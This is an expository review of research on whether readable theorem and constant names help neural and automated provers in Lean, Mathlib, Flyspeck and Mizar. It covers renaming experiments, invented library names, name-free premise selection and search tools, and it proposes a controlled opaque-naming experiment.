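Models trained on human text can gain more from names because they have already learned what "add" means. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested five such models on the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which players build arithmetic from Peano's axioms without Mathlib. Li took 68 problems from the game and scrambled the names of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem.

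The scrambling has six levels. At noise level λ, the software replaces each character of a name with probability λ^2.5, and it also inserts and deletes characters at lower rates. For `add_comm`, which has eight characters, the formula gives these averages:

| Noise level | Chance of replacing each character | Characters replaced in `add_comm` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.8 |
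| 0.6 | 28% | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 57% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 8 |

Names are therefore almost intact at 0.2, mostly recognisable at 0.4 and gone at 1. Each model tried every problem five times at every level, 2,040 attempts in all. The prompt contained the definitions, the earlier theorems and the available commands, so the models could read the statements and didn't have to find anything by name.

Li then tested whether accuracy and response time differed between the noise levels. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if scrambling had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

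| Model | p-value for accuracy | p-value for time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 | below 0.0001 |

All five models took significantly longer with scrambled names. Accuracy fell significantly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li classes as general models. It did not fall significantly for the other three, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Li concludes that the general models had been matching familiar patterns of words, while the reasoning models could follow the logic without them.

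The second half of that conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, and GPT-5's result only just misses the usual threshold. The test, an analysis of variance, checks whether the six averages differ at all and ignores their order, so it can easily miss a small, steady decline. To show that scrambling makes no difference, Li would have had to choose the largest drop that counts as negligible and show that the actual drop was smaller. A significant result for one model and a non-significant result for another also don't establish that the first model lost more.

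The slowdown also has two possible explanations. Li measured the time from sending a request to receiving the answer, and suggests that models need extra work to reconstruct what the scrambled terms mean. But language models process text in tokens, and a string of random Unicode characters usually takes more tokens than an English word, so part of the delay would occur even if the reasoning were the same. Counting the tokens spent on names separately would show how large that part is.

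Scrambling also leaves the structure of arithmetic unchanged, and Li acknowledges that a model might recognise it. Zero, a successor function and induction are a distinctive combination. No model output in the experiment translated the scrambled terms back or mentioned Peano's theory, but a model could use the resemblance without its output mentioning it.

Partly scrambled names sometimes hurt performance more than fully scrambled ones. Li suspects that the remaining fragments distract the models. If so, a developer who wants to remove names should remove them completely.

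The experiment gives little evidence about theorem names in particular, because Li scrambled constants and theorems together. At the highest level of scrambling, a model could read neither `add_comm` nor the plus sign in its statement. Scrambling the constants may account for all the accuracy that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost. The results also may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

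### Lost meaning, or unfamiliar text?

A pretrained model may do worse after a renaming simply because the text is unlike anything it has read. These models also lose accuracy when only the form of the statement changes and the names of constants stay the same. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 488 competition problems of miniF2F, a standard benchmark, into about 5,700 variants and had Lean check a proof that each was equivalent to the original. In one variant, x² + 4x + 4 < 20 became (x + 2)² < 20 and the conclusion "the size of S is 2" became "2 is the size of S".

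When DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote proofs without reasoning first, it solved 78.4% of the original problems in the benchmark's validation half within eight attempts, but only 71.1% of randomly chosen variants. In the test half, the rate fell from 61.7% to 59.7%. When the model reasoned first, it lost 2.2 percentage points in the validation half and 2.5 in the test half, so reasoning made it less sensitive to rewording only in the validation half. Rewording had a much larger effect on some individual problems, where the prover failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in 8 of 16, or even all 16, attempts at a rewritten version.

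Olejniczak and colleagues also had a language model rename the variables and hypotheses in a fifth of the variants. The scores above pool these with all the other rewrites, so we can't tell from them what variable names contribute. If swapping the two sides of an equation can lower a prover's score by several points, a similar drop after a renaming doesn't prove that the names contained any knowledge.

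Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TAOBENCH*, did roughly the reverse by keeping readable names but changing what they refer to. They took 150 exercises from the Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which defines many standard concepts from scratch instead of using Mathlib's definitions. They wrote a Mathlib version of each exercise, and human experts checked that the mathematics was the same. The specialist provers had 128 attempts at each exercise, and the general models had eight.

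| Prover | Solved with Tao's definitions | Solved with Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 41.3% | 69.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.3% | 70.0% |

The gap depends on how many of Tao's own definitions an exercise uses. For the 35 exercises that use none, the specialist provers averaged 67% on Tao's version and 68% on Mathlib's. For the 34 that use ten or more, they averaged 6% on Tao's version and 53% on Mathlib's.

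Tao's names are readable. He calls the natural numbers `Nat` and the convergence of a function to a limit `Convergesto`. So readable names were not enough for a prover that had lost its usual definitions. But a prover working with Tao's version also loses Mathlib's theorems about the concept and has to reprove any it needs. In an exercise on backwards induction, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. Taylor and colleagues attribute the difference to basic facts about addition and order, which are available in the Mathlib version but not in Tao's.

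Taylor and colleagues also hid the definitions and left only the names, the opposite of a renaming test. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 74 solved exercises to 46, and a weaker prover, Kimina-Prover-8B, only from 33 to 30. They reviewed the exercises that provers still solved and found that these used either no special definitions or a few close to Mathlib's. A familiar name apparently lets a pretrained model guess the definition, and the guess is good when the author meant the usual one. This information is in the constant's name, so a theorem name can't replace a hidden definition in this way unless it repeats that name.

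Experiments on ordinary computer code suggest another reason pretrained models depend on names. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in Python programs without changing what the programs do. The programs came from ClassEval, which resembles everyday software, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of solutions to programming contest problems. The researchers asked models to predict each program's output and to summarise its purpose, and another model scored the summaries out of 100.

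| | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a variable name | about 8 characters | about 2 characters |
| Score of GPT-4o's summaries | 87.3, falling to 58.7 | 73.4, falling to 70.1 |
| Outputs predicted correctly at the first attempt | 85.7%, falling to 76.1% | 85.4%, falling to 71.2% |

When summarising one program with its original names, GPT-4o recognised it as the game Minesweeper, but with the names hidden it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Hiding names hardly affected the summaries of contest programs, because names like `a` and `n` contain little information.

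The output predictions are stranger, because a program's output doesn't depend on its names. Accuracy still fell in both collections, and it fell further for the contest programs, whose names were less meaningful to begin with. Le and colleagues suggest that names act as cues for recalling patterns the model has memorised. If a model has seen a well-known solution many times with the variable `n`, changing `n` may stop it from recognising the solution. The same could easily happen with `add_comm`, which a pretrained model will have seen used in similar ways in many Lean files.

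### Changing theorem names and nothing else

The four experiments on provers that change names differ in what they change:

| Experiment | Theorem names | Names of constants | Variable names | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Stern and colleagues | together with constants | together with theorems | tested separately | trained on Rocq only |
| Blaauwbroek and colleagues | together with constants | together with theorems | always absent | trained on Rocq only |
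| Li | together with constants | together with theorems | not targeted | pretrained |
| Olejniczak and colleagues | unchanged | unchanged | changed in a fifth of variants | pretrained |

None of them changes theorem names while leaving constants alone, which is the change that would show whether `add_comm` gives a prover anything beyond its statement. Such a test is fairly easy to design. Take one library and give its theorems four different sets of names. The hash map theorem from Lean's standard library, which relates two ways of looking up a key, would appear as follows:

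| Naming scheme | Name of the theorem | What the name contains |
|---|---|---|
| Human | `getElem?_eq_some_getElem` | the statement, plus people's choices |
| Generated | `getElem?_eq_optionSome_getElem_of_mem` | the statement |
| Opaque | `t4817` | nothing |
| Shuffled | `mul_pos` | a description of some other theorem |

A program like Arnez's can write the generated names without people making choices about individual theorems, so any advantage of human names over generated ones would have to come from human choices. If a prover did better with generated names than with opaque ones, that would show that restating the theorem is useful in itself, as an index is. If it did equally well with all three, theorem names would be of no use to a prover that can read the statements.

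The shuffled names test whether the prover uses names at all. They use the same words as the human names, so the text as a whole is just as familiar, but each name is attached to the wrong theorem. A prover that ignores names should do as well with these as with opaque ones. If it does worse, it relies on the names. This comparison would also help with the problem that Olejniczak and colleagues' results raise, since it separates the effect of false information from that of unfamiliar text.

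Generated names are longer than human ones, so a prover might do better with human names only because they take up less of its input. A fixed rule could shorten each generated name until any further cut would make it ambiguous. The opaque names should then be about as long as the others.

The experiment should use each scheme twice, once with the usual names for constants and once with opaque ones, because a theorem name may be redundant only while the constants are readable. This makes eight versions of the library. Under the generated scheme, the program would build theorem names from the opaque labels, giving something like `c4_eq_c9_c5_of_c2`, which still restates the theorem but contains no English word for a constant.

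Several other routes need closing, or the opaque versions won't really be opaque:

- The theorem to be proved must not show its own name, since a famous name may bring a famous proof to mind.
- Namespaces and file paths have to go, because Passport gained 12.6% from paths alone.
- Opaque numbers should be random. Blaauwbroek and colleagues found that nearby theorems in a library are often relevant to each other, so numbers in library order would be a useful hint.
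- The prover should choose theorems from a list that includes their statements. A model that has to write a name from memory would do badly with `t4817` for reasons unrelated to mathematics, and finding theorems by their statements is a problem of its own.

The prover should be trained from scratch, because a pretrained model would bring in what it had memorized of Mathlib. Graph2Tac is a good candidate because it already has an anonymous version, which reads no names, and a named version, which reads all of them. A first step would be to train two more versions, one that reads only theorem names and one that reads only constant names. Blaauwbroek and colleagues have published their code and data.

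Each version needs more than one training run. Across 20 identical runs of Passport's model, the number of theorems proved varied by up to 38, which suggests a standard deviation of about ten. With ten runs for each version, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 10 × √(2/10), or about 4.5 theorems. The test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 theorems, roughly 1% of the model's average of 1,279. This estimate covers only the randomness of training, and another prover might vary more.

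The two-day version of Graph2Tac, which did as well as the twenty-day one, took 91.5 GPU-hours to train. Ten runs for each of eight versions would therefore take about 7,300 GPU-hours, plus the time to attempt the test proofs. The researchers should also decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as no effect. Otherwise, a nonsignificant result would leave the same doubt as Li's result for GPT-5.

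## Can a prover find the right theorem when names say nothing?

To cite a theorem, a prover has to pick it out of a library. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) reports that Mathlib has more than 285,000 theorems, so each choice takes about 18 bits of information. A reader who knows the naming rules can often get this information by working out what the theorem's name should be. If the name is `t4817`, nobody can work it out, and the prover has to search the statements instead.

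Reading every theorem in Mathlib would take a model too long. *Lean Finder V2* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the English descriptions commonly used to train Mathlib search engines have a median length of 82 tokens. At that length, a model would have to read about 23 million tokens for every goal. It needs an index, which a program can build without the names.

### Names from memory

Unlike a human user, a language model that writes a proof without search tools has no editor to complete its guesses. It has to write each name in full, either from memory or by applying the naming rules to a fact that should be in the library.

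The second method often produces names that look right and belong to nothing. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, quote two such names from a test of 14 models. *Construction-Verification* (2026) gives a third, and *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) gives an example with a constant. Each has a close relative that does exist:

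| Invented name | Nearest real name |
|---|---|
| `Int.toNat_add_of_nonneg` | `Int.toNat_add` |
| `convexHull_eq_sInter` | `convexHull_eq_iInter` |
| `Padic.valuation_nonneg` | `PadicInt.valuation_coe_nonneg` |
| `SimpleGroup` (constant) | `IsSimpleGroup` |

In the first row, the model included a hypothesis in the name that Lean's contributors had left out, and the naming rules allow either. In the second, it used the word for the intersection of a set of sets, but the library's theorem uses an indexed family of sets. *Construction-Verification* takes this error as a sign that the model was recalling memorised patterns instead of reasoning within the formal system. But the fact was correct and Mathlib contains it, so the error was at least partly a failure to locate the theorem.

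The third row is also a mathematical error. A p-adic number's valuation measures how many times the prime p divides it, and 1/p has valuation −1, so the invented theorem would be false without a further assumption. The real theorem is about p-adic integers, whose valuations are never negative.

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in proofs about mathematical analysis, models often make up theorem names by following Mathlib's conventions, or use a real name without its namespace. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems, also lists wrongly guessed names of existing theorems as a type of error.

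Lean reports an "unknown identifier" or "unknown constant" when a name doesn't exist. The share of failures with this error varies widely:

| Source | Task | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Klingner and colleagues | proving competition problems | 5.6% |
| Klingner and colleagues | proving theorems that depend on newly introduced definitions | 9.3% |
| *VeriSoftBench* | proofs in software verification projects | 49% |
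| *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures* | translating competition problems into Lean | 10–21% |
| *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures* | translating undergraduate exercises into Lean | 34–50% |

None of these figures covers theorem names alone. The last two rows cover statements without proofs, so the wrong names there were those of constants. Klingner and colleagues also count invented tactics, and *VeriSoftBench* (2026) classifies each failed proof by its first error message. Still, the two proving studies suggest that models do worse when they haven't seen the names before. In *VeriSoftBench*, where many names are specific to one project, Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same error rate whether it received selected context or the full repository.

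A model's memory of names also goes out of date. *FormalRx* (2026) describes a benchmark problem that fails to compile because it uses `Complex.abs`, an old name for the absolute value of a complex number, and attributes most such failures to changes between versions. When Mathlib's contributors rename something, they keep the old name for several months with a warning that gives the new one (*Growing Mathlib*, 2025). A model trained before the change may keep using the old name long after that period.

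An opaque name would never need correcting, because it doesn't describe the theorem. But a model without search tools would have to memorise hundreds of thousands of arbitrary strings. How the developer chooses those strings affects what happens when the model gets one wrong. If the names are consecutive numbers, a slip from `t4817` to `t4871` cites a different theorem. If they are random strings of seven letters, only about one wrong string in 28,000 names another theorem, so Lean would nearly always report the slip as an unknown name.

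### Looking up a theorem by its shape

The simplest index for a prover that can't guess names is a discrimination tree. It files each theorem under the symbols of its statement. Take four theorems about natural numbers:

| Name | Statement | Symbols in order |
|---|---|---|
| `t17` | a + 0 = a | `=` `+` `_` `0` `_` |
| `t31` | a ≤ a + b | `≤` `_` `+` `_` `_` |
| `t52` | a + b = b + a | `=` `+` `_` `_` `+` `_` `_` |
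| `t88` | a * 0 = 0 | `=` `*` `_` `0` `0` |

Each operation or relation comes before the things it applies to. A variable becomes a blank, `_`, which matches any expression. (Lean's own trees also record types, which this example leaves out.) Theorems that begin with the same symbols share a branch:

```
├── =
│   ├── +
│   │   └── _
│   │       ├── 0
│   │       │   └── _             t17
│   │       └── _
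│   │           └── +
│   │               └── _
│   │                   └── _     t52
│   └── *
│       └── _
│           └── 0
│               └── 0             t88
└── ≤
    └── _
        └── +
            └── _
                └── _             t31
```

Suppose the goal is `x * y + 0 = x * y`. In prefix order, its symbols are `=` `+` `*` `x` `y` `0` `*` `x` `y`.

1. The goal starts with `=`, so the search takes that branch and drops `t31`.
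2. The next symbol is `+`, which rules out `t88`.
3. The tree now has a blank. It matches the whole expression x * y, so the search skips three symbols of the goal.
4. The goal continues with `0`. This matches both the branch for `0` and the branch for a blank, so the search follows both.
5. On the first of these branches, the last blank matches the remaining x * y, and the search arrives at `t17`. On the second, the tree requires `+` but the goal has `*`, so `t52` is out.

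The tree returns `t17`. Lean then has to check that the theorem fits, because blanks don't record whether two variables were the same. For the goal x * y + 0 = x, the tree would also return `t17`, but the check would reject it, since a can't be both x * y and x.

The search never compared the goal with `t31` or `t88` in full, and in a large library it would skip nearly every theorem in the same way. The theorem names appear only at the ends of the branches, so they don't affect the search. Renaming a constant in both the library and the goal, such as + to `c3`, also leaves the shape of the tree and the path of the search unchanged.

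Lean's `exact?` command uses a tree of this kind. It tries the theorems the tree returns and attempts to prove any leftover hypotheses from facts available in the proof. Lean's simplifier, `simp`, looks up parts of the goal in a similar tree, so it can use `t17` inside a longer expression. Users don't have to know the theorem's name beforehand to use either command.

Loogle, a search engine by Joachim Breitner, lets users search for theorems by constant, by a pattern such as `_ * (_ ^ _)`, by the form of the conclusion, or by part of the theorem's name. If theorem names were opaque, only searches by name would stop working. If the constants were opaque too, a human user would need a dictionary to write a query, but a prover trained on the renamed library would already use the new names.

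### Learning from old proofs

Some useful theorems look nothing like the goal. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSearch v2*, give the example of proving that, for a prime p, the polynomial (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) has no factorisation into simpler polynomials with integer coefficients. A short proof uses three theorems from different parts of Mathlib:

| Theorem | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| `geom_sum_mul` | (1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹)(x − 1) = xⁿ − 1 |
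| `Polynomial.cyclotomic_prime` | the p-th cyclotomic polynomial is 1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹ |
| `Polynomial.cyclotomic.irreducible` | cyclotomic polynomials have no such factorisation |

The goal doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials, so neither a search by shape nor a name built from the goal by Mathlib's rules would lead to the third theorem. A human finds that theorem by already knowing about cyclotomic polynomials. A program could learn the connection from earlier proofs that used it.

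Premise selection programs learn such connections from old proofs. They describe each statement by features such as its constants and subterms, much as Aspinall and Kaliszyk's naming program does, and learn which theorems people cited for goals with similar features. An automatic prover then tries to prove a new goal from the theorems selected for it.

*Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck* (Kaliszyk and Urban, 2012) tested this method on the Flyspeck library, where many theorems have names like `HOJODCM`. For each of 14,185 theorems, the system could use only earlier theorems and their proofs. It proved 39% of them within 30 seconds on a computer with 14 processors. By 2014, it could prove 47% of the same theorems, according to their later paper, *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*.

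Flyspeck is not a perfect test of opaque names, because it includes HOL Light's basic library, where names are descriptive. But the learning programs took their features from the formulas, not from the names. One of the 2012 examples shows how little the names matter to the prover as well. The theorem `REAL_EQ_INV` states that x = y exactly when inv x = inv y, where inv x is 1/x. The only substantial fact that its original proof relies on is `REAL_INV_INV`, which states that inv (inv x) = x. The renamed problem is:

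- Given: `c1 (c1 x) = x` for every x.
- Prove: `x = y` exactly when `c1 x = c1 y`.

If x = y, then `c1 x = c1 y` follows immediately. Conversely, applying `c1` to both sides of `c1 x = c1 y` and using the given fact twice gives x = y. The proof needs no division and would work for any function that undoes itself.

The selection step must also detect that the same `c1` appears in the goal and in the given fact. It can learn from earlier proofs which theorems tend to help with goals that contain `c1`. Consistent renaming preserves both kinds of information, so a system trained on the renamed library should do as well as before, apart from incidental effects such as the order in which a prover sorts its symbols.

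Imperfect selection did reduce the number of theorems proved. When Kaliszyk and Urban gave the provers the theorems that people had used in the original proofs, seven provers together proved 50% of the library, against 39% with machine selection. The two setups differed in other ways, so the gap of 11 percentage points only roughly measures the effect of imperfect selection.

Experiments on Mizar, which numbers its theorems, gave similar results. In 2013 the same two researchers reported a system that proved 40% of Mizar's theorems automatically, again in 30 seconds on 14 processors. Training it on a library of about 150,000 formulas took only one to three seconds. Ten years later, Jan Jakubův and colleagues raised the share to about 60%, or 75% when the provers received the theorems used in the human proofs.

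These results show that a prover can find theorems in a large library without descriptive names. They don't show that such names would be useless to a prover, because nobody has a second copy of Mizar with rule-made names to compare.

The constants in Flyspeck and Mizar kept their names in these experiments, though most of the programs used the names only to tell symbols apart. In 2020 Jakubův and colleagues tested a system that couldn't use names even to recognize the same symbol in different problems. The system, ENIGMA Anonymous, guides E, an automatic prover that derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. At each step E has to choose which formula to work on, and ENIGMA Anonymous learns to make that choice without using symbol names.

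One way to make a prover ignore names is to replace each symbol with its kind and number of arguments, so that a + b = b + a and a * b = b * a look the same. Another is to use a neural network that reads a graph in which each symbol is a nameless point connected to the places where it occurs. The graph shows that a symbol occurs twice but not which symbol it is. On problems from Mizar, the neural network did about as well in the same running time as systems that recognised individual symbols.

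That is a harder test than renaming, because `c3` in a renamed library would still mean addition in every problem. But ENIGMA Anonymous selects formulas within a single proof attempt, which is a different task from finding a theorem in a library.

Even an opaque name gives a prover evidence that somebody thought the statement was worth keeping. Kaliszyk and Urban recorded about 1.7 billion small inference steps in Flyspeck, of which 23,323 ended in a named theorem. They point out that this selection doesn't always suit a prover, because some named theorems are duplicates or weaker versions of others, while some strong unnamed facts are proved again and again. Automatic provers did significantly better when useful unnamed facts were added to the library, so a prover doesn't have to be limited to the human selection.

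### Search engines that read English

Newer search engines for Mathlib rely on language models, and most of them reintroduce English. Gao and colleagues built one of these newer engines, LeanSearch v2.

1. A program sorts Mathlib's definitions and theorems so that each comes after everything it refers to.
2. A language model writes an English description of each one, with the descriptions of the things it refers to as context.
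3. A second model turns the statement and its description into an embedding, placing similar meanings close together.
4. The engine converts the user's query into an embedding too, and finds the 50 nearest entries.
5. A third model reads these entries and puts the most relevant first.

Each entry also stores the theorem's full name, but steps 2 to 5 could work without it as long as the statement is readable. If the constants had meaningless names, the model in step 2 would have to infer their meaning from their definitions.

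*Lean Finder* (Lu, Emond and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a search model on more than 1.4 million pairs of queries and Lean statements. GPT-4o wrote 582,102 of the queries to resemble mathematicians' questions, and it also wrote English versions of the statements. The model can also take a proof state (the current goal and its assumptions) as a query, but the proof states in its training data include English explanations of where the proof is going.

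Its successor, Lean Finder V2, shows how much such an engine depends on the usual word for a concept. The theorem `Function.Even.const` states that constant functions are even, meaning that f(−x) = f(x). The engine ranks this theorem first for a detailed query that contains the word "even", but seventh for "constant function invariant under input negation", which describes the same fact.

LeanSearch v2 also has a mode that plans a proof in English, searches for a theorem for each step and revises the plan if it finds none. Gao and colleagues compared this mode with premise selection programs that use only the proof state, testing them on 69 research-level theorems from Mathlib. Each method could suggest ten theorems.

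| Method | Share of the needed theorems found |
|---|---|
| LeanSearch v2, planning mode | 46.1% |
| LeanStateSearch | 9.3% |
| ReProver | 5.5% |
| LeanPremise | 4.8% |

The table doesn't measure what names contribute. The bottom three are designed to suggest the next step of a proof rather than everything the proof will need, and Gao and colleagues attribute their low scores to this difference. The planning mode also had an informal description of the theorem and two large language models. ReProver even reads theorem names, because each theorem in its index begins with its full name.

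The comparison does show how much a prover could lose if its developer allowed only formal data. An English description contains far more human knowledge than a word like `comm`, and a language model trained on human text wrote it. A developer who removes theorem names for safety and then connects the prover to LeanSearch v2 has let more human knowledge in than the names contained. The methods differ a good deal in this respect:

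| Method | What it searches | With opaque theorem names | With opaque constants as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exact?` | shape of the statement | works | works |
| Loogle | constants, patterns or pieces of names | loses search by name | works for users who know the new constants |
| Premise selection on Flyspeck and Mizar | features of statements, old citations | works | works after retraining |
| LeanSearch v2 | statements and English descriptions | should mostly work | needs new descriptions |

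As the last column shows, a formal-only prover is limited to the first and third methods, or to embeddings computed from the definitions themselves, like those in Graph2Tac's anonymous version.

### Do agents still need the names?

By 2026, most serious Lean provers were agents that could run Lean, read its error messages and search the library between runs. Two groups tested search tools with Claude models on FATE-H, a set of 100 hard algebra problems from *FATE*. Gao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fixed loop with eight rounds of correction. Lu and colleagues used Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the newer Sonnet 5.

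| Search tool | Solved in the fixed loop | Solved by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 34.0% |
| LeanExplore | | 27.3% |
| Lean Finder | 12% | 30.7% |
| LeanSearch v2, standard mode | 14% | 36.0% |
| LeanSearch v2, planning mode | 20% | |
| Lean Finder V2 | | 39.3% |

"None" means something different in each column. In the fixed loop, the model had only its memory, while Claude Code could also search Mathlib's source with `grep`, a standard program that finds text in files. With only memory and `grep`, Claude Code solved more problems than it did with two of the specialised search engines. Lu and colleagues suggest that a search engine helps only if its results are good enough to justify the effort of calling it and reading them.

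Memory and `grep` both rely on readable text, which includes more than theorem names. An agent that searches for `convexHull` finds every line that mentions the constant, whatever the theorem is called. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, the library scout's instructions recommend `grep` for finding exact names such as `add_comm`, because it is faster than Loogle, and for finding all lemmas about a concept. They also suggest looking for file names that contain the word "Matrix".

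Better evidence that agents rely on names comes from a test of search itself. Lu and colleagues gave several systems 810 short queries written by people and, separately, 2,526 detailed descriptions of theorems. These are the shares of queries for which the right answer came first:

| System | Short queries | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52.7% | 24.5% |
| LeanSearch v2 | 47.0% | 50.6% |
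| Lean Finder V2 | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Claude Code beat LeanSearch v2 on short queries and did much worse on detailed ones. Lu and colleagues attribute its success on short queries to its knowledge of Mathlib's naming, combined with repeated searches of the documentation. That explanation is plausible, since a short query often resembles a theorem's name, but they didn't test it by changing the names.

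An index of names doesn't always help, though. Nabi and colleagues gave five models the names and statements of theorems whose names began with terms taken from the problem or suggested by the model. On the 488 competition problems of miniF2F, each model solved the same number as before or up to six fewer. Competition problems may need few library theorems, and matching only the start of a name may return many irrelevant ones. Access to Loogle and LeanExplore also didn't raise the success rate of *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes and verifies programs, and the system spent extra computation on searching and summarising the results.

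Search seems to matter more when the library is abstract and unfamiliar. In *LeanCat* (2025), a test on category theory, an agent without search solved 12.0% of the problems and none of the hardest ones. Better search can also reduce the number of attempts, which fell from 16 to seven in one case in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), though a single case is weak evidence.

As agents improve, wrong names become less of an obstacle. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of problems in applied mathematics, compares models that write up to 32 separate proofs with agents that can correct their proofs. Invented or misused library names often contribute to the models' failures. The agents still fail, mainly on long proofs and on mathematics that the library lacks.

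Agents can recover partly because Lean reports an error when a name doesn't exist. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how much Lean's feedback and a search tool each help an agent translate textbook statements into Lean. Feedback raised the success rate by 21.7 to 30.9 percentage points and search by 6.9 to 8.5, depending on how strictly they judged the translations. The figures may differ for proofs, which also cite theorems.

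Opaque theorem names would make some of that feedback less useful. If Lean rejects `Int.toNat_add_of_nonneg`, an agent that knows the naming rules can drop `_of_nonneg` and will find the theorem on its next try. The same agent would have no reason to try any other number after Lean rejects `t4871`, so it would have to search by statement.

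## What does renaming remove, and what survives it?

A prover that searches by statement can work with opaque names, so a developer who wants to keep human knowledge away from it can rename everything. Three laws of arithmetic illustrate most of the effect. The table uses f and g as opaque names for addition and multiplication because they are easier to read than `c3` and `c4`.

| What changes | Addition commutes | Multiplication commutes | Distributive law |
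|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `add_comm`: a + b = b + a | `mul_comm`: a * b = b * a | `mul_add`: a * (b + c) = a * b + a * c |
| Theorem names | `t604`: a + b = b + a | `t29`: a * b = b * a | `t811`: a * (b + c) = a * b + a * c |
| Constants | `add_comm`: f a b = f b a | `mul_comm`: g a b = g b a | `mul_add`: g a (f b c) = f (g a b) (g a c) |
| Both | `t604`: f a b = f b a | `t29`: g a b = g b a | `t811`: g a (f b c) = f (g a b) (g a c) |

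### New theorem names, old constants

If the constants stay readable, anyone who knows Mathlib's naming rules can recover `add_comm` from a + b = b + a, so renaming the theorem removes only what the rules leave open. For the distributive law, that includes the choice between `mul_add` and `left_distrib`, and a prover that sees neither name misses no mathematics. The "left" is pure convention. Lean's `Nat.left_distrib` has the single factor on the left, while *Aligning Concepts across Proof Assistant Libraries* (Gauthier and Kaliszyk, 2017) uses "left distributivity" for (a + b) * c = a * c + b * c, where the sum is on the left.

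Renaming may remove the hint that a short name gives about a theorem's usefulness. Citation counts can replace this hint only for theorems that have citations. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 109,088 of the 243,725 theorems in its data, or 45%, are not cited elsewhere in the library. A count of zero doesn't distinguish the important results that only outside projects use from the theorems that are there only to complete a pair.

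Some human judgements survive renaming because they are recorded outside the names. Lean's users can introduce a result with the keyword `theorem` or `lemma`. The kernel treats both alike, but Mathlib's contributors tend to use `theorem` for major results. Li and colleagues found that results marked `theorem` have 5.2 citations on average and those marked `lemma` have 3.5, so the keyword is a weak sign of importance. File names survive too. On a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones, Mathlib's files and namespaces score 0.71, so a developer who deletes the namespaces but keeps the files keeps much of the same classification.

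### New constants, old theorem names

Renaming only the constants hides very little, because the theorem names give them back. The reader doesn't even need to know the naming rules, only to note where each word and each constant occurs:

| | `add_comm` | `mul_comm` | `mul_add` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add` in the name | yes | | yes |
| `mul` in the name | | yes | yes |
| `comm` in the name | yes | yes | |
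| f in the statement | yes | | yes |
| g in the statement | | yes | yes |

The word `add` occurs in exactly the theorems that contain f, and `mul` in exactly those that contain g. No constant occurs in exactly the theorems named with `comm`, so `comm` must refer to something else that the first two statements share, the swapping of the variables. A reader who knows the naming rules needs only one theorem, `mul_add`. The words in its name follow the order of the symbols, and the statement begins with g and then f, so g is multiplication.

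Aspinall and Kaliszyk's naming program used associations of this kind to get from statements to names, but a reader could also use them to get from names to statements. A constant that appears in a single theorem, next to several other unfamiliar ones, would be harder to identify than a common one such as addition, which appears in hundreds of a library's theorems that the reader could compare.

### Both

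With no readable names left, a reader still knows that f and g are commutative and that g distributes over f. Addition and multiplication fit this description, but so do the union and intersection of sets. So do "the larger of" and addition, because a + max(b, c) = max(a + b, a + c). Further laws tell them apart:

| Law | f is +, g is × | f is ∪, g is ∩ | f is max, g is + |
|---|---|---|---|
| f a a = a | false | true | true |
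| g a a = a | false | true | false |
| f a (g a b) = a | false | true | false |
| f a (g b c) = g (f a b) (f a c) | false | true | false |
| if f a b = f a c, then b = c | true | false | false |

Sets under union and intersection form a distributive lattice, in which all the laws in the first four rows hold. The fourth row also rules out reading f as multiplication and g as addition in arithmetic. The original distributive law would then be a + b * c = (a + b) * (a + c), which fails for a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3 because the two sides are 7 and 12.

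The absence of f a a = a from a library proves little, since perhaps nobody has added it. The presence of the cancellation law in the last row is much stronger evidence. Suppose that f satisfied both laws and was also associative. Then

f a (f a b) = f (f a a) b = f a b,

and cancelling a from both ends gives f a b = b. The same argument with a and b exchanged gives f b a = a. Since f is commutative, a = b, so there is only one element. A library that proves cancellation for f is therefore not about a lattice, except for the trivial lattice with one element.

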